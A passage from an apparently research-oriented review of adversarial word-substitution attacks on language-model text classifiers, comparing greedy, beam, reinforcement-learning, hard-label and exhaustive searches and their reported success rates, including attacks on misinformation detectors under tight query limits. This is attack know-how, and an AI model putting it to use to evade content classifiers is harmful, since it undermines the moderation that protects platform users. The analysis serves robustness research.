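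The rewards also make it hard to tell which edit lowered the probability, because this attack rewards each edit with the total fall since the original text, not the fall at that step. If it makes A and then B, both edits receive 0.079, though B left the probability unchanged. Averaging over many draws should correct some of this, but a neutral edit can still receive a reward because it followed a good edit, as well as because it prepared for one.

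### Learning which word to change

An agent that trains on many texts can do better because it can learn from similar cases which first edits are useful. Fang and colleagues' method, SDM-ATTACK, trains on 2,500 texts for each task. At each step, a neural network chooses a word in the current text, and the attack then replaces it with one of up to 50 synonyms.

The reward is 1 for a successful attack and −1 for a failed one. At intermediate steps, the reward is the drop in the probability of the correct class. The attack subtracts penalties for lost fluency and similarity from every reward. Because the discount factor is 0.9, a word replacement with no immediate benefit can still receive almost full credit for a later misclassification.

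That foresight covers only the choice of word; SDM-ATTACK then takes the synonym with the highest immediate reward. In the "really unusual" review, if the agent chooses "really" first and "truly" is available, the attack will pick "truly" over "extremely", because "extremely" raises the margin. The agent could avoid this by learning to change "unusual" to "odd" first, after which "extremely" is the better replacement. The attack can find a pair like B and C only if at least one of the two edits has the highest immediate reward for its word. Otherwise, it will miss the pair whichever word it changes first.

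Training also reinforces every word choice in a successful attack equally, whether or not it was needed, because the method multiplies the return of the whole attack by the gradient for the whole sequence of choices. Discounting favours shorter attacks, and across thousands of texts the unnecessary choices should matter less.

SDM-ATTACK succeeded more often than TextFooler against BERT on all six datasets when it used the same kind of synonyms. Its lead ranged from 1.2 percentage points on one test of logical inference to 11.7 on news articles. When it used masked-language-model substitutes, it led BERT-ATTACK by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. Fang and colleagues suggest that the agent's task is harder with these substitutes because they change with the current text.

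The improvement probably does not come mainly from delayed effects. An agent trained on short film reviews succeeded on 88.2% of long ones, compared with 89.3% for an agent trained on the long reviews and 56.1% for an untrained agent. The first agent probably carried over knowledge of which kinds of word are worth changing in a film review, and that knowledge would help even if the gains from individual edits simply added up.

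### Learning the substitute as well

XARELLO, which Przybyła and colleagues introduced in *Know Thine Enemy*, learns to choose the position and the replacement together. Its network considers 20 candidate replacements for each position and estimates a value Q for every possible edit to the current text. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best edits afterwards. "Extremely" can therefore receive a high value even though it sets the attack back at first, if the network has learned in training what usually follows.

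The discount factor is 0.5, so a future reward's value halves with each step of delay. If five edits flip the label only when all are made, and the first four bring no reward, the first has a value of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, less than the immediate reward of 0.079 for edit A. The agent also has little chance to try long combinations during training, because it gets only five attempts at a text, each of at most five edits, before moving on to the next.

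During an attack, XARELLO stops learning and always takes the edit with the highest value. It makes ten attempts of up to five edits, then five of up to ten, two of up to 25 and one of up to 50. For long texts, these edit limits are five times higher. Each attempt starts from the original text, and XARELLO lowers the value of edits it has already tried. After a failed attempt that began with A, a later one is therefore more likely to begin with a different edit, which gives some of the benefit of reserved places in a beam.

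Against BERT, the results depended heavily on the length of the text:

| Task | BERT-ATTACK: success | BERT-ATTACK: queries | XARELLO: success | XARELLO: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 77.0% | 147 | 99.5% | 7 |
| Propaganda sentences | 69.7% | 80 | 96.2% | 30 |
| Rumour threads | 43.9% | 774 | 43.6% | 632 |
| News articles | 96.5% | 648 | 58.3% | 564 |

The low query counts exclude training. For fact checking, the agent made 20 passes over 3,200 texts, with up to 25 edits per text in each pass, so training could take up to 1.6 million queries before the first real attack. That much training makes sense only for an attacker who expects to face the same classifier repeatedly, which is the situation Przybyła and colleagues have in mind.

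They attribute the poor results on news articles to the step limit. A long article usually needs many changes, so the agent rarely flips the classification within five edits and rarely gets the final reward it learns from. An article can also fill the input of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives more than 10,000 possible edits at each step. They propose training with longer attempts, like those the attack uses.

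Przybyła and colleagues also compared discount factors of 0 and 0.5, which comes close to directly testing whether credit for later results helps. At 0, the agent learns only from immediate rewards. It could still learn that C is valuable once B is in the text, because the network takes the current text as input, but nothing would train it to choose B first. They report that the results varied little, and they kept 0.5 because it did slightly better. The comparison used a smaller version of the model on propaganda sentences averaging about 22 words. For texts like these, immediate rewards seem to have been nearly enough. The difference should have been larger if flips often depended on a neutral first edit.

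## Finding combinations when only the label is visible

The searches described so far use the classifier's scores to decide which texts to keep or which edits to reward. According to *LBA*, most commercial services don't provide scores. An attacker with hard-label access has to find combinations from the labels alone.

### The missing slope

In the invented review, A, B and C all look neutral to an attacker who sees only labels. Greedy search then has the same trouble with every edit that doesn't flip the label by itself as it has with B and C, even with weak edits whose effects add up. The attacker can't tell which of two failed texts came closer to a flip, and so has no basis for choosing which edit to keep.

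Importance rankings fail for the same reason. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *LimeAttack* that deleting one word hardly ever changes the label, so nearly all the words tie in the ranking.

A failed query also rules out very little. In the review with 20 words and ten substitutes each, finding B and C by trying one pair at a time takes about 9,500 queries on average. An attacker who replaces all 20 words tests 190 pairs in a single query. If the substitutes are chosen at random, one text in 100 contains both B and C, so the attacker needs about 100 queries on average. This works only if the other 18 edits don't cancel the effect of the pair.

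### Starting from a text that has already flipped

Most hard-label attacks therefore change many words first and then work backwards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *SSPAttack*, describe a simple version:

1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label flips.
2. Restore each changed word on its own, and query the classifier to see whether the flip survives.
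3. List the words whose restoration keeps the flip, starting with the one whose restoration brings the text closest in meaning to the original.
4. Restore the listed words one after another, and stop when the next restoration would lose the flip.

Suppose the random start contains edits A, B and C, with a margin of −0.9. Undoing A leaves B and C, with a margin of −0.3, so the label stays flipped. Undoing B instead gives a margin of 1.5, and undoing C gives 1.4, so either change restores the original label. The attack therefore undoes only A and keeps B and C. Two more queries show that both edits are necessary, because B alone and C alone each return the original label.

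The attacker never learns that B has no effect on the original text or that C moves the text further from misclassification. Once the text has flipped, the attacker can see that both edits are necessary. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same fact to estimate the importance of words, by making substitutions in texts that have already flipped and recording which ones change the label.

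An attacker who may change almost every word can easily flip the label. In the SSPAttack experiments, the random first step alone cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 85.0% to 1.0%. Reducing the number of changes is harder. The finished texts differed from the originals in 10.6% of their words, compared with 13.3% for an earlier genetic attack.

SSPAttack also tries to replace the remaining substitutes with closer synonyms. It tests each candidate with the other edits in place, so it can accept a substitute that would have no effect by itself. It then repeats the procedure from the improved text.

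### What restoration guarantees

Software engineers face this problem in debugging when a long list of changes makes a program fail and they want to know which ones matter. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, call a set of changes 1-minimal if undoing any single change makes the failure disappear. In a text attack, a set of word changes is 1-minimal if restoring any one of the original words brings back the original label.

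SSPAttack's restoration step doesn't quite guarantee this, because it stops at the first failure. Suppose that the flipped text has a margin of −1.0, and that restoring P or Q raises the margin by 0.8 while restoring R raises it by 0.1. Any one of these restorations alone would keep the flip. If the attack restores P first, the margin rises to −0.2, and restoring Q next would undo the flip. The attack stops there, although restoring R would only raise the margin to −0.1. A later round may correct this.

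*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later attack, tests all the remaining changed words again after every restoration. Of the restorations that keep the flip, it chooses the one that brings the text closest to the original, and it stops only when none is left, so the final text is exactly 1-minimal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues repeat the tests because each restoration changes how much the others would improve similarity, but repeating them also detects changes in which edits the flip needs. Going from 20 changed words to two takes at most 209 queries.

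This guarantee is complete for a set of two edits, because the attack has already tested all the smaller sets, which are the two single edits and the original text. A two-edit result is therefore a minimal flipping set, and both edits have a delayed effect. For three edits, the attack has tested the pairs but not the single edits, so a full check takes three more queries. For larger sets, the number of untested subsets grows exponentially, and any of them might still flip the label.

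Cleve and Zeller describe a condition, monotony, under which every 1-minimal set is also minimal. Applied to text, it requires that if a set of edits fails to flip the label, all its subsets fail too. The attacker has already tested a 1-minimal set with each edit removed in turn, and none of those smaller sets flipped the label. Every proper subset lies inside one of them, so under monotony it fails too. Real classifiers needn't satisfy this condition, because adding an edit to a flipped text can restore the original label.

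Even a minimal set may be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose the original margin is 2.0 and all gains add up. The random start contains one strong edit, which gains 2.2, and five weak edits, which gain 0.45 each. If the strong edit distorts the meaning most, the attack restores that word first. The five weak edits still gain 2.25, so the flip survives, but any four gain only 1.8. The attack therefore keeps all five weak edits, although the strong edit alone would have flipped the label.

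Restoration also can't introduce a substitute that wasn't in the starting text. If each word has ten possible substitutes, the starting text contains only one of them at each position, and a better combination may use the others. Attackers can search the other substitutes afterwards, as SSPAttack does, or start again from another random text.

*LBA* deals with part of this problem. It criticizes attacks that fix one position and move on to the next, because each decision removes combinations from the search. Its search can return to any position that differed from the original at the start and try another synonym there. Before each query, it considers the new text's similarity and fluency, and how often changes at that position have led to flipped texts. On short film reviews with a limit of 50 queries, its texts against BERT had 14.0% of their words changed, compared with 25.2% for HQA-Attack.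 At 150 queries the figures were much closer, at 12.1% and 14.4%. However, *LBA* never edits a word that the starting text left unchanged, and it keeps a separate count for each position, so it doesn't record which positions matter together.

### Estimating separate word effects from labels

Working backwards uses many queries on texts far from the original. LimeAttack starts from the original text instead and tries to recover the importance ranking that an attacker with scores would have. It uses LIME, which Fazla and colleagues also tried, and fits the additive model to the labels of randomly masked texts:

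g(X) = θ₀ + θ₁I₁ + θ₂I₂ + … + θₙIₙ

Here Iᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and θᵢ is that word's estimated importance. The fit gives more weight to texts closer to the original.

With enough masked texts, this model would rank "superb" and "delightful" highest in the max-pooling example, but the ranking would not show that the attacker has to replace both.

LimeAttack uses only as many masked texts as the review has words, so an 18-word review provides 18 labels for estimating 19 numbers. If all the masked texts kept the original label, they would provide no information about which words matter.

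Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the additive model with a decision tree, which can represent interactions. With 100 queries, the attack on a convolutional network succeeded on 50.1% of short film reviews using the tree and 49.9% using the additive model. With 2,000 queries, the figures were 61.6% and 59.4%. The small improvement may be unrelated to interactions, because SHAP, which also assigns each word a separate contribution, reached 61.2%.

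After ranking the words, LimeAttack runs a beam search. Because it has no margins for choosing which texts to keep, it fills a third of the beam with the texts most similar to the original, a third with the least similar, and a third at random. A neutral edit is therefore as likely to be kept as a helpful one of equal similarity. With a limit of 1,000 queries, attacks on BERT using this rule succeeded on 39.3% of short reviews, compared with 35.8% when only the most similar texts were kept.

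We can learn little about combinations from these results. Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed fewer than 10% of the words, which allows at most one edit in a text of 20 words or fewer, and the short film reviews they used averaged 18 words.

### Words that hold the prediction in place

Liang and colleagues object that LimeAttack scores words independently. PivotAttack looks instead for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the label in place whatever happens to the rest of the text. It measures this with retention precision:

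p_S = the probability that f(z) = f(x)

where f is the classifier, x the original text, and z a random variation of it that keeps all the words in the group S. If the label survives 90 of 100 random maskings of the other words, the estimated retention precision is 0.90. The attack accepts a group once it judges that the value has reached 0.85.

It builds the group one word at a time:

1. Mask words at random in a few copies of the text. If the label hardly ever changes, give up on this text and save the queries.
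2. Treat each single word as a candidate group, and estimate its retention precision.
3. Keep the best candidate. If it doesn't reach the threshold, add each remaining word to it in turn and estimate again.
4. Once a group qualifies, or the queries set aside for this stage run out, replace the words in the group with synonyms.
5. If the label still hasn't flipped, go on to the other words, in the order of their estimates from the earlier steps.

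Liang and colleagues illustrate this with the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline". The word "great" had the highest retention precision of any single word, but its precision was below the threshold. Adding "character" raised the precision above the threshold, so the two words became the pivot set.

Each estimate takes queries, and dividing them evenly would waste many on hopeless candidates. PivotAttack therefore treats the choice of which candidate group to query as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses which slot machine to play. Each query returns a reward of 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. The attack calculates upper and lower bounds on every group's retention precision, then queries the groups it can't yet separate, usually one just above the threshold and one just below.

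The bandit algorithm comes with a formal guarantee:

P(p_S ≥ p_best − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The chosen group should be at most ε worse than the best one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Liang and colleagues used ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.85, which makes the guarantee very weak. The guaranteed chance that the chosen group comes within 0.9 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1, is only 15%.

The attack also has few queries for the task. It reserves 80 of its 100 queries for finding the group, which is between four and five per word in an 18-word review but only 0.6 per word in a 133-word restaurant or business review. It can reuse some queries because one masked text keeps many words visible, but its estimates for long texts must still be rough.

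### Which edits a pivot set points to

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) gives the exact relation between groups of words that always hold the label in place and sets of words that an attacker can change to flip it. The label can't flip while any one of these groups is untouched, so every flipping set must include at least one word from each group, though not necessarily the whole group. The minimal flipping sets are exactly the sets of words that meet this condition with no unnecessary words.

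In the max-pooling example, "superb" alone is enough to keep the label, and so is "delightful". The attacker has to change both, so the pair comes from two separate one-word groups. The same is true of B and C, because leaving either word unchanged prevents the flip.

PivotAttack would probably accept "superb" or "delightful" alone as a complete group and stop looking. Replacing that word wouldn't flip the label, so the attack would go on to the remaining words. The other of the two should rank near the top of these, so the attack could still find the combination.

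Suppose that keeping both "great" and "character" preserves the label even when other words change, and that no other group of words does this. Changing either word would then be enough to flip the label, given a suitable substitute. A pivot set of two words is therefore not evidence that a flip needs two edits, although Liang and colleagues present these groups as a way to find effective multi-word edits. PivotAttack's groups preserve the label only most of the time, so this reasoning applies to them only approximately.

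PivotAttack can also miss combinations because of how it chooses substitutes. For each word in the group, it favors the synonym that keeps the whole text closest in meaning to the original. If a combination needs a less similar synonym that doesn't flip the label on its own, the attack has no criterion for keeping that synonym.

### Results with 100 queries

PivotAttack succeeded on more texts than seven other hard-label attacks in most comparisons at 100 queries. Against BERT, it succeeded on 47.5% of short film reviews, compared with 41.3% for the next best attack and 40.1% for LimeAttack. It tied for first on longer restaurant and business reviews, at 9.7%, and came second on product reviews. Against a version of the language model Qwen2.5 trained for the task, it succeeded on 32.1% of the short film reviews but only 3.9% of the longer restaurant and business reviews.

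Most of these successes probably involved no combination. On short film reviews, the successful attacks on BERT changed 5.9% of the words on average, or about one word in 18. On the longer reviews they changed 1.0%, or about 1.3 words in 133. The results mainly show that PivotAttack is good at finding a single vulnerable word quickly.

Liang and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. These are the results against a recurrent network with 100 queries:

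| Version of PivotAttack | Restaurant and business reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| Random words in place of the pivot set | 13.7% | 46.0% |
| Fixed limit on the share of words changed | 14.4% | 47.2% |
| Random order for the words outside the pivot set | 16.6% | 50.2% |

Choosing the group of words carefully helped, but random words did nearly as well on the short reviews. In a separate test with 300 queries, leaving out the bandit step lowered the success rate from 15.2% to 13.6% on the longer reviews and from 49.8% to 46.3% on the short ones. Oddly, the complete attack did slightly worse in this test than in the one with 100 queries.

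None of these tests shows whether groups are better than single words. Replacing the pivot set with random words removes all the information about importance, not only the information about combinations. A more useful comparison would rank words by their individual retention precision and leave the rest of the attack unchanged.

PivotAttack also builds its groups greedily, extending only the best group found so far. It can miss two words that hold the label only when both are kept, just as greedy search misses B and C. In a positive review containing "not bad", for example, keeping "bad" without "not" would probably make a negative label more likely, so the search could reach the pair only by choosing "not" first. Liang and colleagues suggest beam search as a remedy but didn't use it because the bandit step already takes so many queries.

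### Running several attacks in sequence

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) combines whole attacks instead of individual edits. Different attacks succeed on different texts, so a second attack may find a flip that the first one missed. OASIS runs three attacks in a fixed order, with a shared limit of 1,000 queries. Each attack starts from the original text, and only the unused queries carry over. If one attack has found B but not C, the next doesn't receive B, so it can't build on that partial combination.

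Seven attacks can form 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 different sequences of three. Chen and colleagues searched these with a genetic algorithm, testing candidates on 100 short film reviews to balance a high success rate against few changed words. The search ran for ten generations of 30 sequences each, so testing all 210 might have taken no more computation, though they considered that impractical. The chosen sequence was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, which picks important words with the help of a separate local model, and finally TextHacker.

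The experiments also compare HQA-Attack, which works backwards from a flipped text, with LimeAttack, which works forwards from the original. An attack counted as successful only if it changed at most 10% of the words and kept a high similarity score. The table gives success rates for short film reviews and for the longer restaurant and business reviews:

| Classifier | Texts | HQA-Attack | LimeAttack | OASIS |
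|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | short | 43.8% | 31.6% | 44.8% |
| DistilBERT | long | 73.9% | 19.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5, trained for the task | short | 37.5% | 22.9% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5, trained for the task | long | 61.3% | 16.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5, not trained for the task | short | 18.5% | 47.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5, not trained for the task | long | 16.1% | 38.3% | 40.1% |

With 1,000 queries, working backwards did much better against the trained classifiers, especially on long texts. On the long reviews, HQA-Attack's successful texts for DistilBERT had 3.9% of their words changed, or about five words. That fits the idea that starting from a heavily edited text helps when changing the label takes several edits, though these may have been weak edits whose effects added up. Against the untrained model, the forward attack did much better, and the results don't explain why.

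Running attacks in sequence usually improved on the best single attack by only a few percentage points. The largest gain was against a convolutional network on short reviews, where OASIS succeeded on 52.3% of texts and the best single hard-label attack succeeded on no more than 36.5%. Since the sequence was given no extra queries, a single search must have missed many permitted edits that would have flipped the label on these reviews.

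These experiments don't establish that the order of the attacks matters. Chen and colleagues compared their sequence with others that contained different attacks, but they never ran the same three in another order. On a set of Yahoo questions, HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8% of texts against the trained Qwen2.5, while a sequence that began with HQA-Attack succeeded on 49.5%. This is hard to explain, because adding more attacks after HQA-Attack should not have lowered the success rate.

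## How much greedy search misses, and what wider search costs

One attack can cause more misclassifications than another without finding more delayed effects. It may have had looser constraints, more substitutes or more queries. Even when these are equal, a wider search may do better because it avoids edits that interfere with one another, or because it wastes fewer of its allowed word changes.

### What would count as evidence

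A fair comparison gives every search the same substitutes and constraints and a stated limit on queries. The texts of interest are those that the wider search flips and greedy search does not. To learn whether delayed effects explain them, the experimenter has to take each altered text apart:

1. List the n edits in the altered text, and query the classifier with every smaller combination of them. There are 2ⁿ − 2, leaving out the full set and the original text.
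2. Pick out the minimal flipping sets.
3. If such a set has two or more edits, make each one alone and record its gain.
4. Add up these separate gains. If the sum is smaller than the original margin, the edits could not have flipped the label without reinforcing one another.

Suppose greedy search has flipped the invented review's label with edits A, B and C. Of the six smaller combinations, only B and C together flip the label. Their separate gains, 0 and −0.1, add up to far less than the margin of 2.0, so this flip depends on the interaction between them. Three edits that each gain 0.8 would pass the second step but not the fourth, because their gains add up to 2.4, which exceeds the margin.

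The test takes 30 queries for five edits, far fewer than the thousands that a wide search can use on one text. An attacker with hard-label access can carry out only the first two steps. The published comparisons mainly give success rates, query counts and the share of words changed. These figures show much more clearly how many texts greedy search misses than why it misses them.

### Wider beams with the same substitutes

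Yoo and colleagues varied the search method while keeping the substitutes and constraints fixed. They attacked BERT and a recurrent network in 15 settings, with no limit on queries. Beam search with a width of 8 succeeded more often than plain greedy search in all 15, by 0.2 to 6.4 percentage points, with an average of 2.1.

The table shows some of the results against BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets. HowNet is a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. The ranked search orders words by the effect of deleting each one.

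| Texts and substitutes | Ranked greedy | Plain greedy | Beam of width 8 | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, WordNet | 54.0% (40) | 59.4% (69) | 65.8% (303) | 65.4% (2,078) |
| Short film reviews, HowNet | 53.6% (59) | 78.6% (214) | 81.2% (632) | 82.4% (2,039) |
| Restaurant and business reviews, WordNet | 54.3% (238) | 63.2% (1,480) | 67.3% (9,674) | 74.9% (28,971) |
| Restaurant and business reviews, HowNet | 91.9% (364) | 93.2% (3,668) | 95.6% (19,810) | 96.6% (62,346) |

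In these settings, beam search used about three to seven times as many queries as plain greedy search but still missed many successful attacks. On the longer reviews with WordNet synonyms, particle-swarm search flipped another 7.6% of the texts, so a beam of width 8 poorly approximates the best possible attack.

In the second row, dropping the word ranking raised success by 25 points, far more than the 2.6 points gained by widening the beam from 1 to 8. Delayed effects are unlikely to explain the 25 points, since plain greedy search also judges one edit at a time. The paper describes the ranked search as working through all the words, but its pseudocode ends the search at the first word that has no permitted substitute. If the software did the same, many attacks stopped early for a reason unrelated to the classifier. The 73.6% success rate of PWWS on these texts fits that explanation, because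 PWWS tends to put such words last. The ranked search may also have used up the permitted change in meaning on substitutions that gained little.

Beam search also changed the fewest words. On longer reviews where every search caused a misclassification using WordNet synonyms, beam search changed 4.5% of the words, plain greedy search changed 4.8%, and the ranked search changed 9.4%. About half of the ranked search's edits were therefore avoidable, so counting the edits in its successful texts would greatly overstate how many are needed to cause a misclassification.

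Zhan and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2022. In one test, they attacked a convolutional classifier on 500 restaurant and business reviews with HowNet substitutes:

| Search | Success | Queries per text | Hours for 500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy, by deletion | 91.64% | 234 | 0.4 |
| Plain greedy | 96.38% | 3,327 | 7.6 |
| Beam of width 8 | 97.84% | 18,327 | 58.7 |
| Particle swarm | 98.51% | 51,341 | 111.8 |

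Beam search changed the classifier's prediction on about seven more texts than plain greedy search, but took more than two days longer. Particle-swarm search changed it on about three more than beam search.

These small differences partly reflect how easy long reviews are to attack. Greedy search left only 3.6% of them unflipped, so no other search could have improved on it by much. On short film reviews, with the same classifier and source of substitutes, greedy search succeeded on 77.7%, beam search on 81.3% and genetic search on 88.4%. So at least 10.7% of the short reviews could be flipped, but greedy search missed them.

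The genetic result is odd, because Yoo and colleagues had found genetic search better than the beam in only one of their 15 settings. Both studies attacked a recurrent network on short film reviews with HowNet substitutes, but genetic search beat greedy search by 1.0 point in the earlier study and by 6.7 points in the later one. Yoo and colleagues had rewritten the crossover step because the original could produce texts that broke the constraints, and a difference in that step might explain some of the disagreement. There is no single figure for how much greedy search misses, even for one kind of classifier and one collection of texts.

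Zhan and colleagues' method, PARSE, comes closer to testing joint edits directly. It uses the deletion test described earlier to find words whose rank is unstable, groups those that are neighbours in the ranking, and replaces all the words in a group at once. If B and C fell into the same group, it could try them together without first keeping either one.

With a beam of width 8, PARSE matched plain greedy search's 96.8% success rate on the long reviews with about a third of the queries. In a separate test on short reviews, removing the groups lowered PARSE's success rate from 80.4% to 77.2%. That is some evidence that joint edits help, but the version with groups may have done better because it tried more texts. Groups in the long reviews averaged more than nine words. Nine words with one substitute each give 512 combinations, more than the 378 queries that the narrowest version of PARSE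 used for a whole text, so either most words in a group had no substitute or the search skipped most of the combinations.

### Undoing and exchanging edits

Local search also keeps only one text, but it can correct some of greedy search's mistakes by reversing earlier choices. At each step, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues considers adding, removing, or replacing an edit, and makes whichever change raises the score most. It stops when none of these changes raises the score.

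In the earlier example with edits P, Q and R, greedy search took P, added Q and got stuck at a margin of 0.3. Local search can then exchange P for R, which flips the label.

B and C are harder to find because the text with A alone is a local optimum, so local search stops there, just as greedy search does. The algorithm then compares its final set of edits with the set of all the edits it left out, and returns the better one. In the invented review, the edits left out are B and C, so the algorithm returns them.

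Liu and colleagues include this step because their proof of a performance guarantee needs it, but the step hardly ever applies to real texts. If any word has three or more possible substitutes, the edits left out include at least two for that word, and no text can contain more than one of them.

Local search succeeded more often than plain greedy search in all six settings where both used the same substitutes. In five of them the difference was only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. In the sixth, long film reviews classified by BERT, local search succeeded 94.2% of the time against 91.2%, with 4,332 queries instead of 3,967. The improvement over TextFooler's ranked search was much larger. On short film reviews classified by BERT, replacing ranked search with local search raised success from 78.6% to 92.9% and the number of queries from 128 to 614. As in the experiments by Yoo and colleagues,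 most of that improvement probably comes from comparing all the words at every step, and little from the ability to undo an edit.

Liu and colleagues also checked how often the attack's score is submodular, the property under which greedy search has a guarantee. They sampled 100 texts from each of three collections, and only one of the 300 passed. Because the score is a probability, edits can fail this test even when their effects on the margin merely add up. A check on margins would better show whether edits reinforce one another.

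### When queries are scarce

Much of the work since then has focused on using fewer queries. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, point out that attacks which send many queries are easier to detect. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, use fewer queries to find important words by removing whole sections of a text at a time. They keep the section whose removal weakens the classifier's prediction most, divide it again, and finally test its words one by one.

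Removing sections of text, such as sentences, could reveal redundant words that ordinary rankings miss. If "superb" and "delightful" are in the same sentence, removing it exposes their joint effect, but if they are in different sentences, removing either sentence alone has no effect. Even when they share a sentence, the advantage disappears when the search starts testing single words.

The experiments by Belde and colleagues also show that wider search can add little when the attacker may change as many words as necessary. On long film reviews, ordinary word-by-word selection succeeded on 98% of texts against a classifier made from the language model Llama 3, with about 430 queries per success. A perfect search could have flipped at most another 2%. Against DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, the same method succeeded on 70%, and the remaining 30% could contain many missed combinations or none.

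When queries are tightly limited, a wide search can do worse than a narrow one. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, allowed 50 queries per text because they estimate that social media sites accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user. Their attack, TREPAT, uses a language model to reword parts of the text, splits each rewording into small changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in", and combines these with a beam of width 5. A simpler version submits whole rewordings without splitting them.

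They compared it with BERT-ATTACK and with a beam attack that a team including Fazla and Krauter had entered in a 2024 competition. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Task | Average words | BERT-ATTACK | Beam attack | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, whole rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 | 34.6% | 24.0% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact checking | 41 | 30.9% | 10.1% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
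| Rumour threads | 320 | 5.3% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| News articles | 709 | 0% | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-ATTACK's zeros occurred because it ran out of queries while ranking the words, before it had changed any. The ranking tests each word, which takes 709 queries for a 709-word article. A version that took the words in random order succeeded on 11% of the articles. The beam attack had the highest combined score, which also rewards similarity to the original text, only when the limit rose to 250 queries.

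TREPAT also uses beam search, so this comparison is not evidence against beam search itself. The attacks also drew on different changes, and Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that they had not properly adapted the competition entry to small budgets. The last column is more relevant to delayed effects. A whole rewording makes many edits in one query, whether or not any of them would help alone, so it can hit on a combination that a step-by-step search would take hundreds of queries to reach. However, whole rewordings stray further from the original text. In fact checking, their average similarity of meaning was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for small changes.

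### Flips that need only one word

An attack can't benefit from combining edits if one edit is enough. *Single Word Change is All You Need*, which appeared in the journal *Expert Systems* in July 2025, reports how often this happens. The study attacked BERT with TextFooler and with BAE and CLARE, two attacks that take their changes from a masked language model:

| Attack | News: success | News: successes with one changed word | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: successes with one changed word |
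|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

One-word successes thus range from about a sixth to two thirds of the total. The remaining texts are only candidates for delayed effects, because some of them must have needed only one edit. A greedy attack that starts with the wrong word keeps that edit even if a later one would have flipped the label by itself.

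The study also presents an attack that changes only one word. For every word in the classifier's vocabulary, it estimates the share of correctly classified training texts that the word could flip by replacing another word. The attack then tries the 50 words with the highest shares at every position in a new text, and selects from the successful results by fluency and similarity. It succeeded on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of film reviews, higher rates than TextFooler achieved with no limit on the number of edits.

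The two attacks search different texts, so that result doesn't show that combinations hardly matter. *Single Word Change is All You Need* does not require the new word to be a synonym. One of its examples of a powerful word is "online", which repeatedly changed the label of business news to technology when existing attacks inserted it. A reader might well agree with the new label in some of those cases. Estimating the power of each word also requires the classifier's gradients, which most attackers don't have. When only near-synonyms are available, a single edit usually has less effect, so the attacker needs combinations more.

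### Trying every permitted text

All the searches above leave some permitted texts untried, but when the text is short and the edits are few, a researcher can check every permitted version. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) does this to measure what it calls exhaustive accuracy, which counts a text as correct only if the classifier labels every version correctly. A 56-token text with up to four deleted stop words and two synonym substitutions has at most 68,002 versions, which a computer can check easily. Because the check covers every version, it finds neutral and adverse edits as reliably as strong ones.

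Yang and colleagues, whose word-by-word beam search approximates an exhaustive search, also carried out real exhaustive checks. They allowed five substitutes per word and tested every combination of up to four edits. For 20 replaceable words, the number of texts is

20 × 5 + 190 × 5² + 1,140 × 5³ + 4,845 × 5⁴ = 3,175,475

Nearly all of these come from the last term. The table shows the share of texts for which some permitted combination flipped BERT's label:

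| Edits allowed | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Sentence pairs (logical inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 12.7% | 71.4% |
| up to 2 | 40.0% | 25.9% | 88.0% |
| up to 3 | 56.5% | 38.5% | 92.4% |
| up to 4 | 67.5% | not tested | 93.6% |

These results are the strongest evidence that delayed-effect edits are common. If a text flips with two edits but with no single edit, both are delayed-effect edits. Among texts that flipped with up to four edits, 70% of the short film reviews and 24% of the sentence pairs could not be flipped with one. The table doesn't distinguish edits that reinforce one another from weak edits that add up, but the same enumeration could if the experimenter recorded margins as well as labels.

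The exhaustive figures also show roughly how many possible flips the heuristics miss. Yang and colleagues ran three attacks against BERT on short film reviews, with the same five substitutes per word, and let each attack change up to a quarter of the words. TextFooler succeeded on 33.8% of reviews, particle-swarm search on 60.7% and their own beam-like search on 65.0%. An exhaustive check of pairs alone found flips for 40%, more than TextFooler did. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and a quarter of the words can be more or fewer than four. Still, TextFooler seems to have found only about half of the reviews that could be flipped, and the beam-like search nearly all of them.

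The results for sentence pairs suggest that some of TextFooler's misses did not require a combination of edits. TextFooler succeeded on 63.6% of pairs, but in the exhaustive check a single edit was enough for 71.4%. The attack could change only one sentence in each pair. That sentence averaged eight words, which limited the attack to about two edits, and starting with the wrong word could use up one of them.

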